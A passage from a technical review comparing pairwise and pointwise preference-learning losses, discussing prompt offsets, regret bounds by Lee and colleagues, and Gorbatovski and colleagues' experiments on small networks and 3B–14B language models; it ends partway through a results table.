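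On synthetic data with dependent labels, Dembczyński and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage for the pointwise logistic loss. It also beat a pairwise logistic method on three of five benchmark datasets, and the pointwise exponential loss beat its pairwise counterpart on four. So pairwise losses have no general advantage over pointwise losses.

These proofs also treat "good" as a property of the item itself. In preference data, whether a response is chosen depends on its opponent. A response that wins 90% of its comparisons against weak opponents has a higher $\eta$ than one that wins 60% against strong ones, and a pointwise loss will rank it higher even if it is worse. The Bradley-Terry loss takes the opponent's score into account. More capacity would not correct the pointwise ranking, because even a perfect estimate of $\eta$ would put the two responses in the same order.

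### What a free intercept does

Statisticians had to deal with something very like the prompt offset long before anyone trained language models on preferences. In a matched study, a researcher pairs each patient with a healthy person of, say, the same age and sex, and asks which other factors predict the illness. Logistic regression can give each pair its own intercept $c$ to absorb everything the two people share. Conditional logistic regression gets rid of the intercept instead, by using the fact that exactly one of the two is ill. With scores $r_1$ and $r_2$,

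$$P(\text{first is ill} \mid \text{exactly one is ill}) = \frac{e^{c + r_1}}{e^{c + r_1} + e^{c + r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a reward model trained on preference pairs is performing conditional logistic regression with one matched pair per comparison.

Fitting the intercepts instead adds a parameter for every pair, and the fitted model exaggerates the strength of preferences however much data there is. As the previous section showed, cross-entropy with the best intercept for each pair equals twice the pairwise loss with the score gap halved. A linear model's weights are therefore exactly twice as large as under conditional logistic regression. The gaps keep their signs, so the ranking does not change.

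For the exponential loss there is a stronger result, and it holds for models of limited capacity. Ertekin and Rudin (2011), in *On Equivalence Relationships Between Classification and Ranking Algorithms*, consider scores that are weighted sums of fixed features plus one intercept. Let

$$S_+ = \sum_{\text{good}} e^{-f}, \qquad S_- = \sum_{\text{bad}} e^{f}$$

where $f$ is the score. The classification algorithm AdaBoost minimizes the pointwise loss $S_+ + S_-$. The ranking algorithm RankBoost minimizes a pairwise loss, the sum of $e^{-(f_{\text{good}} - f_{\text{bad}})}$ over all pairs of a good and a bad item, which factors into $S_+ S_-$. Adding an intercept $c$ turns the pointwise loss into $e^{-c}S_+ + e^{c}S_-$, and the best choice of $c$ reduces it to

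$$2\sqrt{S_+ S_-}$$

Both losses therefore have the same best weights, however few features the model has. Ertekin and Rudin also show that counting every bad item $C$ times changes only the intercept. Their proof assumes that the minimum exists at finite weights. An earlier proof by Cynthia Rudin and Robert Schapire covers the remaining cases.

Later work relaxed the requirement that training reach the exact minimum. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) does this for unlimited data and unrestricted functions. In *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024), a bound on AdaBoost's estimation error implies a bound on RankBoost's, provided that for any input and any score, some function in the set assigns that score to that input.

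The equivalence is consistent with the capacity argument because the whole list shares one intercept. If the list contains responses to many prompts, the product $S_+ S_-$ includes every combination of a chosen and a rejected response, even when they answer different prompts. With 1,000 prompts and one pair for each, only 1,000 of the million combinations are real preference pairs. The pointwise exponential loss is then equivalent to a pairwise loss in which 99.9% of the terms are comparisons that no judge made.

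The three-prompt example, which has three real pairs and six pairs across prompts, shows the effect. Minimizing the pointwise exponential loss with a free intercept gives weights of about (0.19, 0.22), which put the third pair in the wrong order, as cross-entropy did. Minimizing a pairwise exponential loss on the three real pairs gives weights that rank them all correctly.

No such equivalence is known for the logistic loss that most preference learning uses, because its sum over pairs does not factor. Ertekin and Rudin's experiments suggest that none can hold.

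### Learning reward differences when the offset is out of reach

Lee and colleagues study a problem in which somebody has already measured a numerical reward for each response, such as a rating or the output of a reward model. There are $n$ prompts with $m$ responses each. In what follows, $r$ stands for a reward and $f$ for the model's score. Their main assumption is that the true reward has two parts:

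$$r^*(x,y) = f^*(x,y) + b^*(x)$$

The model can represent $f^*$, but $b^*$ can be any function of the prompt. $b^*$ might reflect how hard the prompt is or how generous its rater was, but it doesn't affect which response is best.

The three-prompt example satisfies this assumption if its rewards are the least-squares targets of +1 and −1. Then $f^*$ is twice feature A, and $b^*$ is the set of prompt intercepts 4, 0 and −4, which the two-weight model cannot represent. The offset comes from feature A, not from the rewards, which average zero for every prompt.

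Lee and colleagues compare two ways of fitting $f$. Value regression is pointwise and minimizes the average of

$$\big(f(x,y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

over all the responses. Value difference regression, or difference regression for short, is pairwise. It minimizes the average of

$$\Big(\big[f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2$$

over pairs of responses to the same prompt. The offset $b^*$ cancels in the second bracket. Going through all the pairs might seem slow, but the same loss can be computed by subtracting the average error for each prompt and squaring what is left, which takes no longer than value regression.

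Both methods are judged by their centred error, the mean squared difference between score and true reward after subtracting each prompt's average from both. A small centred error means that the model picks good responses, because it limits regret, the reward lost by picking the response the model scores highest instead of the best one. Regret is at most $2\sqrt{K-1}$ times the square root of the centred error, where $K$ is large when a response that could rank first is rare in the data. With two equally common responses, $2\sqrt{K-1}$ is 2, and if every prompt has a candidate that makes up only 1% of the data, it is about 20.

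The first theorem covers a model that can represent a finite number $M$ of functions. $F$ is the largest absolute score any of them can give, $R$ is a bound on the rewards, and $s^2$ is a bound on the noise variance. The misspecification error $\varepsilon$ is the smallest mean squared error that any of the $M$ functions achieves on the true rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the centred error of value regression is at most

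$$2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{22F^2 + 4FR}{n} + \frac{18s^2}{nm}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta}$$

and that of difference regression is at most

$$\frac{8}{3}\left(\frac{7F^2}{n} + \frac{12s^2 + 8FR}{nm}\right)\log\frac{2M}{\delta}$$

The most important difference is the $2\varepsilon$, which no amount of data shrinks because it is not divided by the number of prompts or responses. One $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best available function, and the other comes from the difficulty of finding that function in a finite sample. Lee and colleagues show that a more elaborate estimator can avoid the second $\varepsilon$. Difference regression has neither term, because under their assumption $f^*$ matches every reward difference exactly.

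The terms in $F^2$ reflect how much the model must generalize from the training prompts to new ones. They shrink only as $n$ grows, since more responses to the training prompts provide little information about new prompts. Noise averages out over all $nm$ responses in both methods. The term $FR$ shrinks as $n$ grows in value regression, but as $nm$ grows in difference regression. This difference matters if rewards vary much more between prompts than between responses to the same prompt.

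Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, $F$ and $s^2$ are both 1, and $R$ is 10. With 8 responses per prompt, the factor in front of the logarithm is 0.064 for value regression and 0.049 for difference regression. With 64 responses, the factor barely changes for value regression, at 0.062, but falls to 0.023 for difference regression. These figures exclude the $2\varepsilon$ term.

A model with enough capacity could eliminate $\varepsilon$ by learning the offset as well, but under this bound value regression would then need more prompts to reach the same accuracy. If the true offset were one of $B$ candidate functions, combining each candidate with each of the $M$ original functions would give up to $MB$ functions, and $\log M$ in the bound would become $\log M + \log B$. $F$ would also grow, because the scores would have to match the level of the rewards.

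### A case where the pointwise method always picks the worse response

Lee and colleagues also constructed a case in which value regression fails and difference regression succeeds, since a smaller upper bound on the error does not prove that the error itself is smaller. Two prompts are equally common, and each has the same two possible responses. Response 1 is better by 0.125 for both prompts. Prompt 1 has an offset of 0.75, and the data contain mostly response 2 for prompt 1 and mostly response 1 for prompt 2. The table gives the rewards, scaled so that the maximum possible reward is 1, with each response's share of the data for its prompt in brackets.

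| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.875 (25%) | 0.75 (75%) |
| Prompt 2 | 0.125 (75%) | 0 (25%) |
| Average in the data | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |

Response 2 has the higher average only because it appears more often with the high-reward prompt. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The model has two functions to choose from, neither of which depends on the prompt. The correct one, $f^*$, scores the responses 0.125 and 0, and the other scores each response by its average in the data. The second function has a mean squared error of 0.105, against 0.281 for $f^*$, so value regression selects it and picks the worse response for both prompts. The regret of 0.125 does not shrink with more data. With 100 prompts drawn at random, value regression makes this mistake with a probability above 99.9%.

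Difference regression gives $f^*$ a loss of zero. The other function gets a positive loss if at least one prompt in the data has both responses, because it predicts a difference of −0.25 where the rewards differ by +0.125. With 100 prompts and two or more responses per prompt, the chance that no prompt has both responses is below $10^{-20}$.

The offset causes the failure only when it is correlated with something that distinguishes the responses, as it was in the three-prompt example. If both responses were equally common for both prompts, their averages would be 0.5 and 0.375, and value regression would rank them correctly despite the offset.

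### Linear models and the cost of taking differences

For linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of $d$ features, neither method is always better. The bound for value regression again contains $\varepsilon$, along with smaller misspecification terms that shrink as the data grow. The bound for difference regression has none of these terms, but it depends on how much the features vary between responses to the same prompt, and this variation can be small in the direction that matters.

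In one example, Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single prompt and a single feature, which equals 1 for most responses and 2 for a rare type. The model has one weight, $\theta$, and predicts a reward of $\theta$ for a common response and $2\theta$ for a rare one. If there is no offset, every common response helps value regression estimate $\theta$, which is also the difference between the two types. Difference regression learns only from pairs that contain one response of each type. If 1% of responses are rare, about 2% of pairs are mixed in this way. By the standard least-squares formulas, difference regression then has roughly 100 times the squared error of value regression.

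Value regression has this advantage because it estimates the difference between responses from the general level of the rewards. This is valid if the model is correct. If the reward also contains an offset, part of that offset is wrongly included in the estimated difference. Lee and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, because taking differences removes the bias caused by the offset but can increase the estimate's random error.

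Difference regression can also have the advantage when a feature describes only the prompt and is rarely present, because value regression has to estimate that feature's weight from a few examples, while difference regression can ignore it. The bound for difference regression depends on $d_C$, the number of feature directions that vary within prompts, which is never larger than $d$. When there is no misspecification, Lee and colleagues also derive a sharper bound for value regression. Its main noise term is never larger than that of difference regression, even though counting parameters seems to favour the pairwise method.

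This gives some support to the ICML account of Gorbatovski and colleagues, in which the pairwise advantage disappears once the model has ample capacity. A model that can represent the offset has no misspecification error, which removes the main reason to prefer differences. With little data, the pointwise method may even perform better.

### Experiments on the trade-off

Lee and colleagues tested the trade-off on synthetic data in which they could separately vary the offset and how informative the comparisons were. The "prompts" were random points on a five-dimensional sphere, the "responses" were the eight corners of a cube, and the model was linear with 15 weights. The part of the reward that the model could represent depended only on which of two opposite faces a corner belonged to. For each prompt, the data favoured one face and contained responses from the other with a fixed probability.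 The researchers generated eight versions of the problem and, for each version, 20 training sets of 200 prompts with eight responses per prompt.

The table shows the regret of value regression minus that of difference regression, so a positive number means the pairwise method has lower regret. The size of the offset is relative to the typical size of $f^*$.

| Share of responses from the rarer face | No offset | Offset 0.25 | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
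|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.0813 | +0.2485 |
| 10% | −0.0007 | +0.0033 | +0.0157 | +0.0592 | +0.1978 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | 0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0012 | +0.0045 |

Without an offset, value regression was better in all eight versions whenever the rarer face appeared at all, but only by a tiny margin. At a share of 2%, an offset a quarter the size of the signal cancelled this advantage, and larger offsets made difference regression better by a much wider margin. In the top row, however, the data never contain both faces for the same prompt, so difference regression has no information about which face is better and does far worse, even with a large offset. In the bottom row, the offset is uncorrelated with the responses and does almost no harm.

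The researchers also mixed the two losses, choosing the mixture by cross-validation with the difference loss on held-out prompts. When both faces appeared in the data, the mixture did about as well as the better of the two methods. So in practice, a practitioner doesn't need to know the size of the offset in advance, as long as the data contain the relevant comparisons.

A second experiment used real language-model outputs. Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, covering chat, mathematics, programming and summarization, and had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct write 1,000 responses to each. They averaged the model's final hidden states to represent each response as 3,072 numbers, then trained linear scorers to predict from these numbers the rewards that three existing reward models gave. They trained the scorers on 800 prompts, with between 2 and 512 labelled responses for each,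 and used them to pick the best of the 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts.

With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, difference regression had clearly lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 responses, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. With fewer than 64 responses, the advantage was not always reliable, and preference datasets often have only two per prompt. The experiment also kept the features and the scorer's size fixed, so it did not test what happens as capacity grows. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it does not isolate the reason for the difference.

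Their third experiment came closest to ordinary preference learning. They trained small scorers on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to guide a step-by-step search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. The pointwise scorers learned numerical estimates of how likely each step was to lead to a correct answer. The pairwise scorers learned only which of two steps had the higher estimate, using a logistic loss. With a linear scorer, the pairwise method solved 16 of 100 test problems and the pointwise method solved 15. With a small neural network, they solved 13 and 10. Each result comes from a single run of the search, and a difference of three problems in 100 could easily be due to chance.

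### Preference labels, logistic losses and neural networks

The theorems of Lee and colleagues assume numerical rewards whose noise is independent across responses. Preference labels break the independence assumption, because if one response in a pair is chosen, the other must be rejected. They also don't show the size of the difference in reward, which difference regression fits.

The squared loss also matters because it makes the effect of the offset easy to calculate, since the offset adds to the error. With a logistic loss, the same shift affects some responses a lot and others hardly at all, depending on how high their scores already are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an offset in the true rewards still cancels from the preferences, so the same reason to expect a pairwise advantage applies. But Lee and colleagues have no bounds for this case and list it as an open question.

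In principle, the theorem for finite classes applies to neural networks, because a network with a million 16-bit weights can represent only finitely many functions. But there are so many that $\log M$ could reach about 11 million. Even with $F$ at 1, the bound for difference regression would stay above 1 until there were some 200 million prompts. The theorem also assumes that training finds the function with the lowest loss, which gradient descent may not do. Gradient descent can reach different functions on two losses with the same minimum, and the proofs don't cover this.

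The assumption that the model can represent $f^*$ may be the hardest to defend for a small language model. Lee and colleagues prove that without it, no learning method can avoid the cost of misspecification in the worst case. For any method there is a reward function that forces an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\sqrt{K\varepsilon} + R\sqrt{\frac{K\log_2 M}{nm}}\right)$$

where $K$ again measures how rare the relevant responses are. The misspecification in this proof affects one response and not the other, so taking differences does not remove it. A small model may well have this kind of misspecification in addition to being unable to represent the offset. Lee and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether their assumption holds for language models.

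## An experiment with networks of one to eight hidden units

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether prompt offsets can cause a gap between pairwise and pointwise losses by training tiny neural networks on artificial preference pairs, with and without a built-in offset. Without the offset, all the losses produced equally good rankings at every network size. With it, pairwise losses produced better rankings in networks of intermediate size, and the advantage vanished in larger ones, as the ICML account predicts. It is less clear that the smaller networks lacked capacity, because even a network with one hidden unit can rank every pair correctly.

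### How the experiment works

For each run, the researchers drew 2,000 prompts, each a random number $x$ between 0 and 1, and gave every prompt two responses with random qualities between 0 and 1. They centred the qualities by subtracting the pair's average, so 0.9 and 0.3 became 0.3 and −0.3. In one condition, the centred quality was the response's observed value $v$, and in the other, they added 0.9 to it for both responses whenever $x$ was below 0.5 to get $v$. They labelled the response with the higher $v$ as the chosen one, with practically no noise in the labels.

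The network takes $x$ and the value of one response and outputs a score. It has one hidden layer of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 8 ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus an intercept and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With the usual intercepts, such a network has between 5 and 33 parameters. The researchers trained each network on 1,600 pairs for 100 passes through the data, then used it to rank the remaining 400. They repeated every configuration with 1,000 random seeds.

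The score here is a plain number rather than a function of probabilities, so DPO, SimPO and ORPO become the same loss. The other losses are IPO, ASFT, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues fixed β at 1 for all the losses. Fixing β matters less here than in a language model because the network can scale all its scores through its output weights. Cal-DPO is an exception because β scales only part of its loss.

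### Why the offset hurts a pointwise loss

The offset moves the boundary between chosen and rejected responses for half of the prompts.

| Prompts | Rejected values | Chosen values | Right threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ of 0.5 or more | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| $x$ below 0.5, with the offset | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.9 |

The network can rank responses without using $x$, because any score that rises with $v$ puts every pair in the right order. A pointwise loss also requires a value of 0.3 to score high when $x$ is 0.8 and a value of 0.7 to score low when $x$ is 0.2, which is impossible if the score depends only on $v$ and rises with it. Values between 0.4 and 0.5 can belong to a chosen response for one prompt and a rejected response for another. The network therefore has to use $x$ to compute the threshold for each prompt. Without the offset, the threshold is 0 for every prompt,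 and $v$ itself satisfies both kinds of loss.

For a pair with centred qualities of 0.3 and −0.3 and a network whose score is $v$, the pairwise logistic loss is 0.44 with or without the offset. Binary cross-entropy is 1.11 without the offset and 1.30 with it. If the network multiplies its scores by ten, the pairwise loss falls to 0.002 in both cases. Binary cross-entropy falls to 0.10 without the offset but rises to 6.00 with it, because the rejected response now scores 6. Strengthening the one feature that ranks the responses therefore raises the average pointwise loss, unless the network also learns to subtract the offset.

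### Measuring the offset in a network's scores

To see whether the networks removed the offset, Gorbatovski and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC₁. It measures how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts and how much lies between the two responses to the same prompt. If $\hat b(x)$ is the average of the two scores for a prompt, then for two responses

$$\text{ICC}_1 = 2\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat b(x)]}{\operatorname{Var}[r(x,y)]} - 1$$

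where the variance in the numerator runs over prompts and the one in the denominator over all responses. The total variance is the variance of the midpoints, $V_b$, plus the mean squared distance of a score from its pair's midpoint, $V_d$. The formula is therefore the same as

$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{V_b - V_d}{V_b + V_d}$$

It equals −1 if every prompt has the same average score and 0 if the two sources of variation are equal, and it approaches 1 if nearly all the variation is between prompts.

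In the experiment, a network that scores each response by its value has an ICC₁ of −1 when there is no offset. With the offset, $V_b$ is 0.2025 and $V_d$ is about 0.042, so the same network has an ICC₁ of 0.66. If it instead scores each response by $v + 1.35x$, it cancels three quarters of the offset's variance, and ICC₁ falls to 0.10 without changing the ranking. To return to an ICC₁ of −1, the network has to subtract 0.9 for exactly the prompts that received the offset.

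ICC₁ does not change when all the scores grow by the same factor or shift by the same amount. It can fall because the offsets shrink or because the gaps within pairs widen, so a low value alone does not prove that a network has learned to subtract the offsets. The researchers also computed ICC₁ for their trained language models.

### Results with and without the offset

Without an offset, all the losses reached the same accuracy at every size, and ICC₁ approached −1 as the networks grew. This control condition rules out the simpler explanation that pointwise losses are harder to train with these learning rates.

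With the offset, the results depended on size:

| Hidden units | Ranking accuracy | ICC₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | confidence intervals overlap substantially | falls a little under pointwise losses |
| 3 | pairwise losses more clearly ahead | falls further under pointwise losses |
| More than 4 | all losses about equally high | stays higher under pairwise losses |

Under pairwise losses, ICC₁ levelled off well above the values it reached under pointwise losses. The remaining offset did not harm the larger networks' ranking. Since the two conditions differ only in the offset, it must account for the difference between the losses in these networks.

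The paper's first version, from February 2025, contains a simpler experiment. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the Bradley-Terry loss with binary cross-entropy in networks of one and three hidden units, over 100 runs, and tuned β as well as the learning rate. The losses did about equally well with one unit, but the pairwise loss did better with three. To the researchers, the advantage seemed to grow with capacity, but they had not tested larger networks. When the later experiment extended the range to eight units, the advantage disappeared. For these networks, at least, that result favours the ICML account over the February one.

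The two experiments appear to conflict on one point. The February description reports a gap at three units and mentions no offset, but the later experiment found no gap at any size when the offset was 0. Centring may explain this. The February data were pairs of numbers with the larger one chosen, and the description does not mention centring. If the numbers in each pair were drawn independently, some prompts had two high values and others two low ones, and the expected ICC₁ of the values was 0, not −1.

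But offsets of that kind are random, so a network that takes $x$ and one response as input cannot predict or remove them, whatever its capacity. A large enough network would still rank the responses correctly, because a response with a higher value is still more likely to be the chosen one. This makes it harder to attribute the gap in the February experiment to networks using capacity to subtract offsets.

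### Can one hidden unit rank the responses?

On the ICML account, the losses perform alike in very weak models because the task is too hard under either loss. Yet the ranking task needs only one hidden unit. The score

$$r = \max(0,\; x + v)$$

ranks every pair correctly in both conditions. With the offset, $x + v$ is never negative, so the score always rises with $v$. Without it, the sum can be negative for a rejected response but not for a chosen one, so the chosen response still scores higher.

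With a single unit, training also has little room to worsen the ranking in exchange for a better threshold. The score is monotonic in $v$, and its direction is the same for all prompts. If that direction is right, the network cannot reverse any pair, though it can produce a tie when the unit outputs zero for both responses. In the earlier model with two weights, the second feature could reverse a pair, but here two responses to the same prompt differ only in $v$. Even a weighted sum of $x$ and $v$, with no hidden layer, would rank every pair correctly after training on binary cross-entropy to its minimum, because chosen responses have higher $v$ on average and the weight on $v$ is therefore always positive.

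If one-unit networks rank poorly, failed training is more likely to be the cause than a lack of capacity. A ReLU unit whose weighted input starts out negative for every training example outputs zero, and gradient descent cannot change its weights. A one-unit network with a dead unit like this gives every response the same score, whatever the loss. Larger networks are less likely to fail this way because all their units would have to be dead. If each unit independently had a 10% chance of starting out dead, 10% of one-unit networks would fail but only 0.1% of three-unit networks. Average accuracy would then rise with size even though the small networks could represent a perfect ranking.

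The overlapping intervals at one unit are inconclusive. With 1,000 runs, a 95% confidence interval for mean accuracy extends at most about 3 percentage points either way, and only 0.3 points if the standard deviation across runs is 5 points. Substantial overlap therefore means that the averages are close or that accuracy varies a lot between runs, as it would if some had failed completely. The distribution of accuracy across seeds would distinguish these two cases. One could also start a one-unit network at the perfect ranking above and check whether training with a pointwise loss moves it away.

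The gap at three units raises a similar question, because three units are enough to satisfy a pointwise loss too. One can copy $v$, and the other two can form a steep ramp that equals 1 for $x$ below 0.5 and 0 above it. The network then computes

$$r = K\,\big(v - 0.9 \cdot \text{ramp}(x)\big)$$

with a large constant $K$. If the ramp takes up the range from 0.495 to 0.505, this score has the right threshold for 99% of prompts, and it ranks every pair correctly. A steeper ramp does better still. The three-unit networks fell short of this under pointwise losses, so what limited them was probably the difficulty of finding such a solution in 100 passes, since it requires very large weights. Larger networks offer gradient descent more ways to get close. The gap at three units therefore reflects what a network of that size reliably learns, and not its capacity in the strict sense.

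### Learning rates and the choice of offset

For each loss, size and condition, the researchers tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test pairs. Normally they would use a separate validation set, because picking the best of several test results overstates accuracy. Averaging over 1,000 seeds keeps that bias small, and the bias affects all the losses. More importantly, they chose learning rates for accurate ranking rather than low loss. A pointwise loss may rank best at a learning rate that leaves it far from its minimum, so the reported gap could understate the harm of minimizing it fully.

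The shape of the offset may matter as much as the number of units. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a sudden step at $x = 0.5$, which is hard for a small ReLU network to fit. If the offset had risen linearly with $x$, a single unit could have subtracted it exactly while still ranking every pair. If it had been a different random number for each prompt, even eight units would have been far too few. The offset also had nearly five times the variance of the differences in quality, and the researchers report no results for offsets of intermediate strength. The network sizes at which the gap appears and disappears are therefore specific to this design. Lee and colleagues varied the strength of the offset in their simulations but kept the size of their model fixed.

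The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, since adding an offset was enough to make pointwise losses rank worse in some networks. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the results "strong evidence" for why pairwise methods work better in some regimes common in real data. That claim is too strong for these networks, because each one receives the quality of a response as a number, separately from the offset, and so needs almost no capacity to rank responses. A language model has to judge quality from text, and its scores depend on probabilities that must sum to one. The experiment doesn't test whether a language model's offsets are large, whether they are hard to remove, or whether removing them takes up capacity the model would otherwise use to judge quality.

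The researchers liken networks with one hidden unit to Llama 3.2 3B trained on general instructions, those with three units to Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same data, and those with more than four to the 3B model on an easier summarization task. But they published all three language-model results in February 2025, before they added the experiment with offsets, so the resemblance is not a successful prediction.

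## Eight losses compared on language models from 3B to 14B parameters

Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained five language models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using each of the eight losses. On average, the pairwise losses did better than the pointwise ones in every setting, by between a third of a percentage point and more than five points. In both model families that they trained at two sizes, the lead was greater for the larger model. The ICML account predicts that the lead should shrink again once a task becomes easy enough. This did not happen in any larger model, although there is a hint of it in the results on one easy mathematics benchmark.

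### One pipeline for all eight losses

Every model went through SFT and then trained for one pass over a set of preference pairs with one of the losses. The comparison covered three tasks.

| Task | Models | SFT examples | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) | Llama 3.2 3B | 41,947 | 73,396 |
| General instructions (UltraChat for SFT, UltraFeedback for preferences) | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | 207,865 | 61,135 |
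| Step-by-step mathematics (part of UltraInteract) | Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B | 78,080 | 52,864 |

For summarization, GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 500 posts with reference summaries. For general instructions, the researchers used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. The researchers also ran MT-Bench on the two Llama models, with the language model Kimi K2.5 as the judge. No judge is needed for mathematics because a program can check the final answer.

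Moving the SFT term out of ORPO and ASFT into a separate stage improved both methods, but ORPO improved much more. In a preliminary comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback as the only training data, the original one-stage versions had length-controlled win rates of 14.8% for ORPO and 14.5% for ASFT. With a separate SFT stage and no SFT term in the loss, the rates rose to 24.1% for ORPO and 16.4% for ASFT. Comparing only the original versions would therefore have shown almost no difference between the two losses, probably because both contain the same SFT term and it accounts for much of the performance of the one-stage versions.

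### Why equal tuning matters

On Llama 3.1 8B, the best β was 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO, 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO. Using the same β for every loss would have made some of them perform much worse, so Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with four learning rates per value. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

As published, ASFT has no β, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1. Tuning β alone raised ASFT's length-controlled win rate on Llama 3.1 8B by 8.27 points and ORPO's by 3.46. After tuning, ORPO led ASFT by 7.4 points. Without tuning, the lead would have been about 12.2 points, and roughly two fifths of it would have come from leaving β untuned. On summarization, tuning added 43.4 points to ASFT and 7.0 to ORPO, narrowing the gap from about 39 points to 3.

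The hyperparameter search was somewhat uneven across the losses. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO was tried with only one learning rate. On the Qwen models, it was tried with eleven values of β and several margins, while DPO was tried with six values of β. This unevenness doesn't seem to have caused the pairwise lead, because DPO had the highest average of all eight losses at both Qwen sizes despite its smaller search.

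The range of learning rates is a more serious concern. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO) did best at the lowest rate tested, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest. The best rate for each of these five losses may lie outside the range, and a wider search could narrow or widen the gap.

A lucky run could also have skewed the comparison, because the researchers trained only once per setting and compared the best result for each loss. To check this, they averaged each loss's top three settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest average among the pairwise losses was ORPO's 25.7% and the highest among the pointwise losses was Cal-DPO's 22.8%, a gap too large for a lucky setting to explain.

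### Results by model and task

The table gives the mean score of each group of losses at their best settings. The leads come from the unrounded scores.

| Model and task | Measure | Pairwise mean | Pointwise mean | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summarization | win rate against reference summaries | 91.1% | 90.8% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general instructions | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 11.0% | 10.5% | 0.49 |
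| Mistral 7B, general instructions | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 23.8% | 22.0% | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 27.7% | 22.6% | 5.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | mean of six benchmarks | 29.7% | 28.8% | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | mean of six benchmarks | 32.3% | 30.8% | 1.49 |

The Mistral row compares IPO and SimPO with NCA and Cal-DPO. The other rows average all eight losses.

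On summarization, the pairwise losses' small lead comes entirely from ASFT, a pointwise loss that won 87.2% of comparisons. The other three pointwise losses averaged 91.9%, above the pairwise mean, and APO-Zero had the highest win rate of all at 92.6%. With 500 posts, a win rate near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of these differences are noise. Scores this high also leave little room for a gap. The result fits both accounts of the role of size, because the model is small, which is the condition in the February account, and the task is easy for it, which is the condition in the ICML account.

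On general instructions, with the same data, the pairwise losses had a much larger lead in the 8B Llama model than in the 3B one. In the 3B model, DPO and IPO scored 11.4% and 11.2%, but SimPO and ORPO, at 10.6% and 10.7%, were level with the best pointwise losses. In the 8B model, even the lowest pairwise score, DPO's 26.8%, was above the highest pointwise score, NCA's 23.2%. This again fits both accounts, which predict a larger lead in a stronger model.

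Mistral 7B has almost as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, and there too every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both benchmarks, though the margin was smaller. Among the four losses in the table, the pairwise losses led by a mean of 1.8 points on Mistral and 4.7 points on Llama 3.1 8B. On Arena-Hard, Mistral scored 22.3% with SimPO, 15.9% with IPO and 12.7% with Cal-DPO, so the gap between the two pairwise losses was twice the gap between IPO and the pointwise Cal-DPO. This does not fit well with the researchers' conclusion that the kind of loss is the main determinant of quality, at least for this model and benchmark.

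On mathematics, Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the two kinds of loss as comparable at 7B and clearly separated at 14B. At 7B, SimPO scored below both Cal-DPO and ASFT. At 14B, the lowest pairwise average (SimPO, 31.5%) was half a point above the highest pointwise average (Cal-DPO, 31.0%). This is the only comparison between model sizes within a single release of a model family, and the pairwise lead grew with size. Taken at face value, that favours the February account, in which larger models benefit more from a pairwise loss. The result is also consistent with the ICML account if the mathematics pairs were hard for the 7B model and of intermediate difficulty for the 14B model.

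### Changing the loss while keeping the score

DPO and NCA differ in more than whether they pair responses, so group averages mix several effects. ORPO and ASFT are a cleaner comparison because, without their SFT terms, they differ only in whether the two scores enter the loss together or separately. ORPO led ASFT by 0.04 length-controlled points on Llama 3.2 3B and by 7.4 on Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers built two more such comparisons for the Qwen models. One uses the score from AlphaPO, a variant of SimPO that bends the average log-probability with a parameter α:

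$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{-\alpha/|y|}\right)$$

As α approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's score. The other uses a score derived from the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference model:

$$r(x,y) = -\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

For each score they trained one model with the Bradley-Terry loss and one with binary cross-entropy.

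| Score | Qwen 2.5 7B: pairwise, pointwise | Lead | Qwen 2.5 14B: pairwise, pointwise | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7%, 29.0% | 0.63 | 32.8%, 30.8% | 1.99 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5%, 29.2% | 0.23 | 31.6%, 29.2% | 2.35 |
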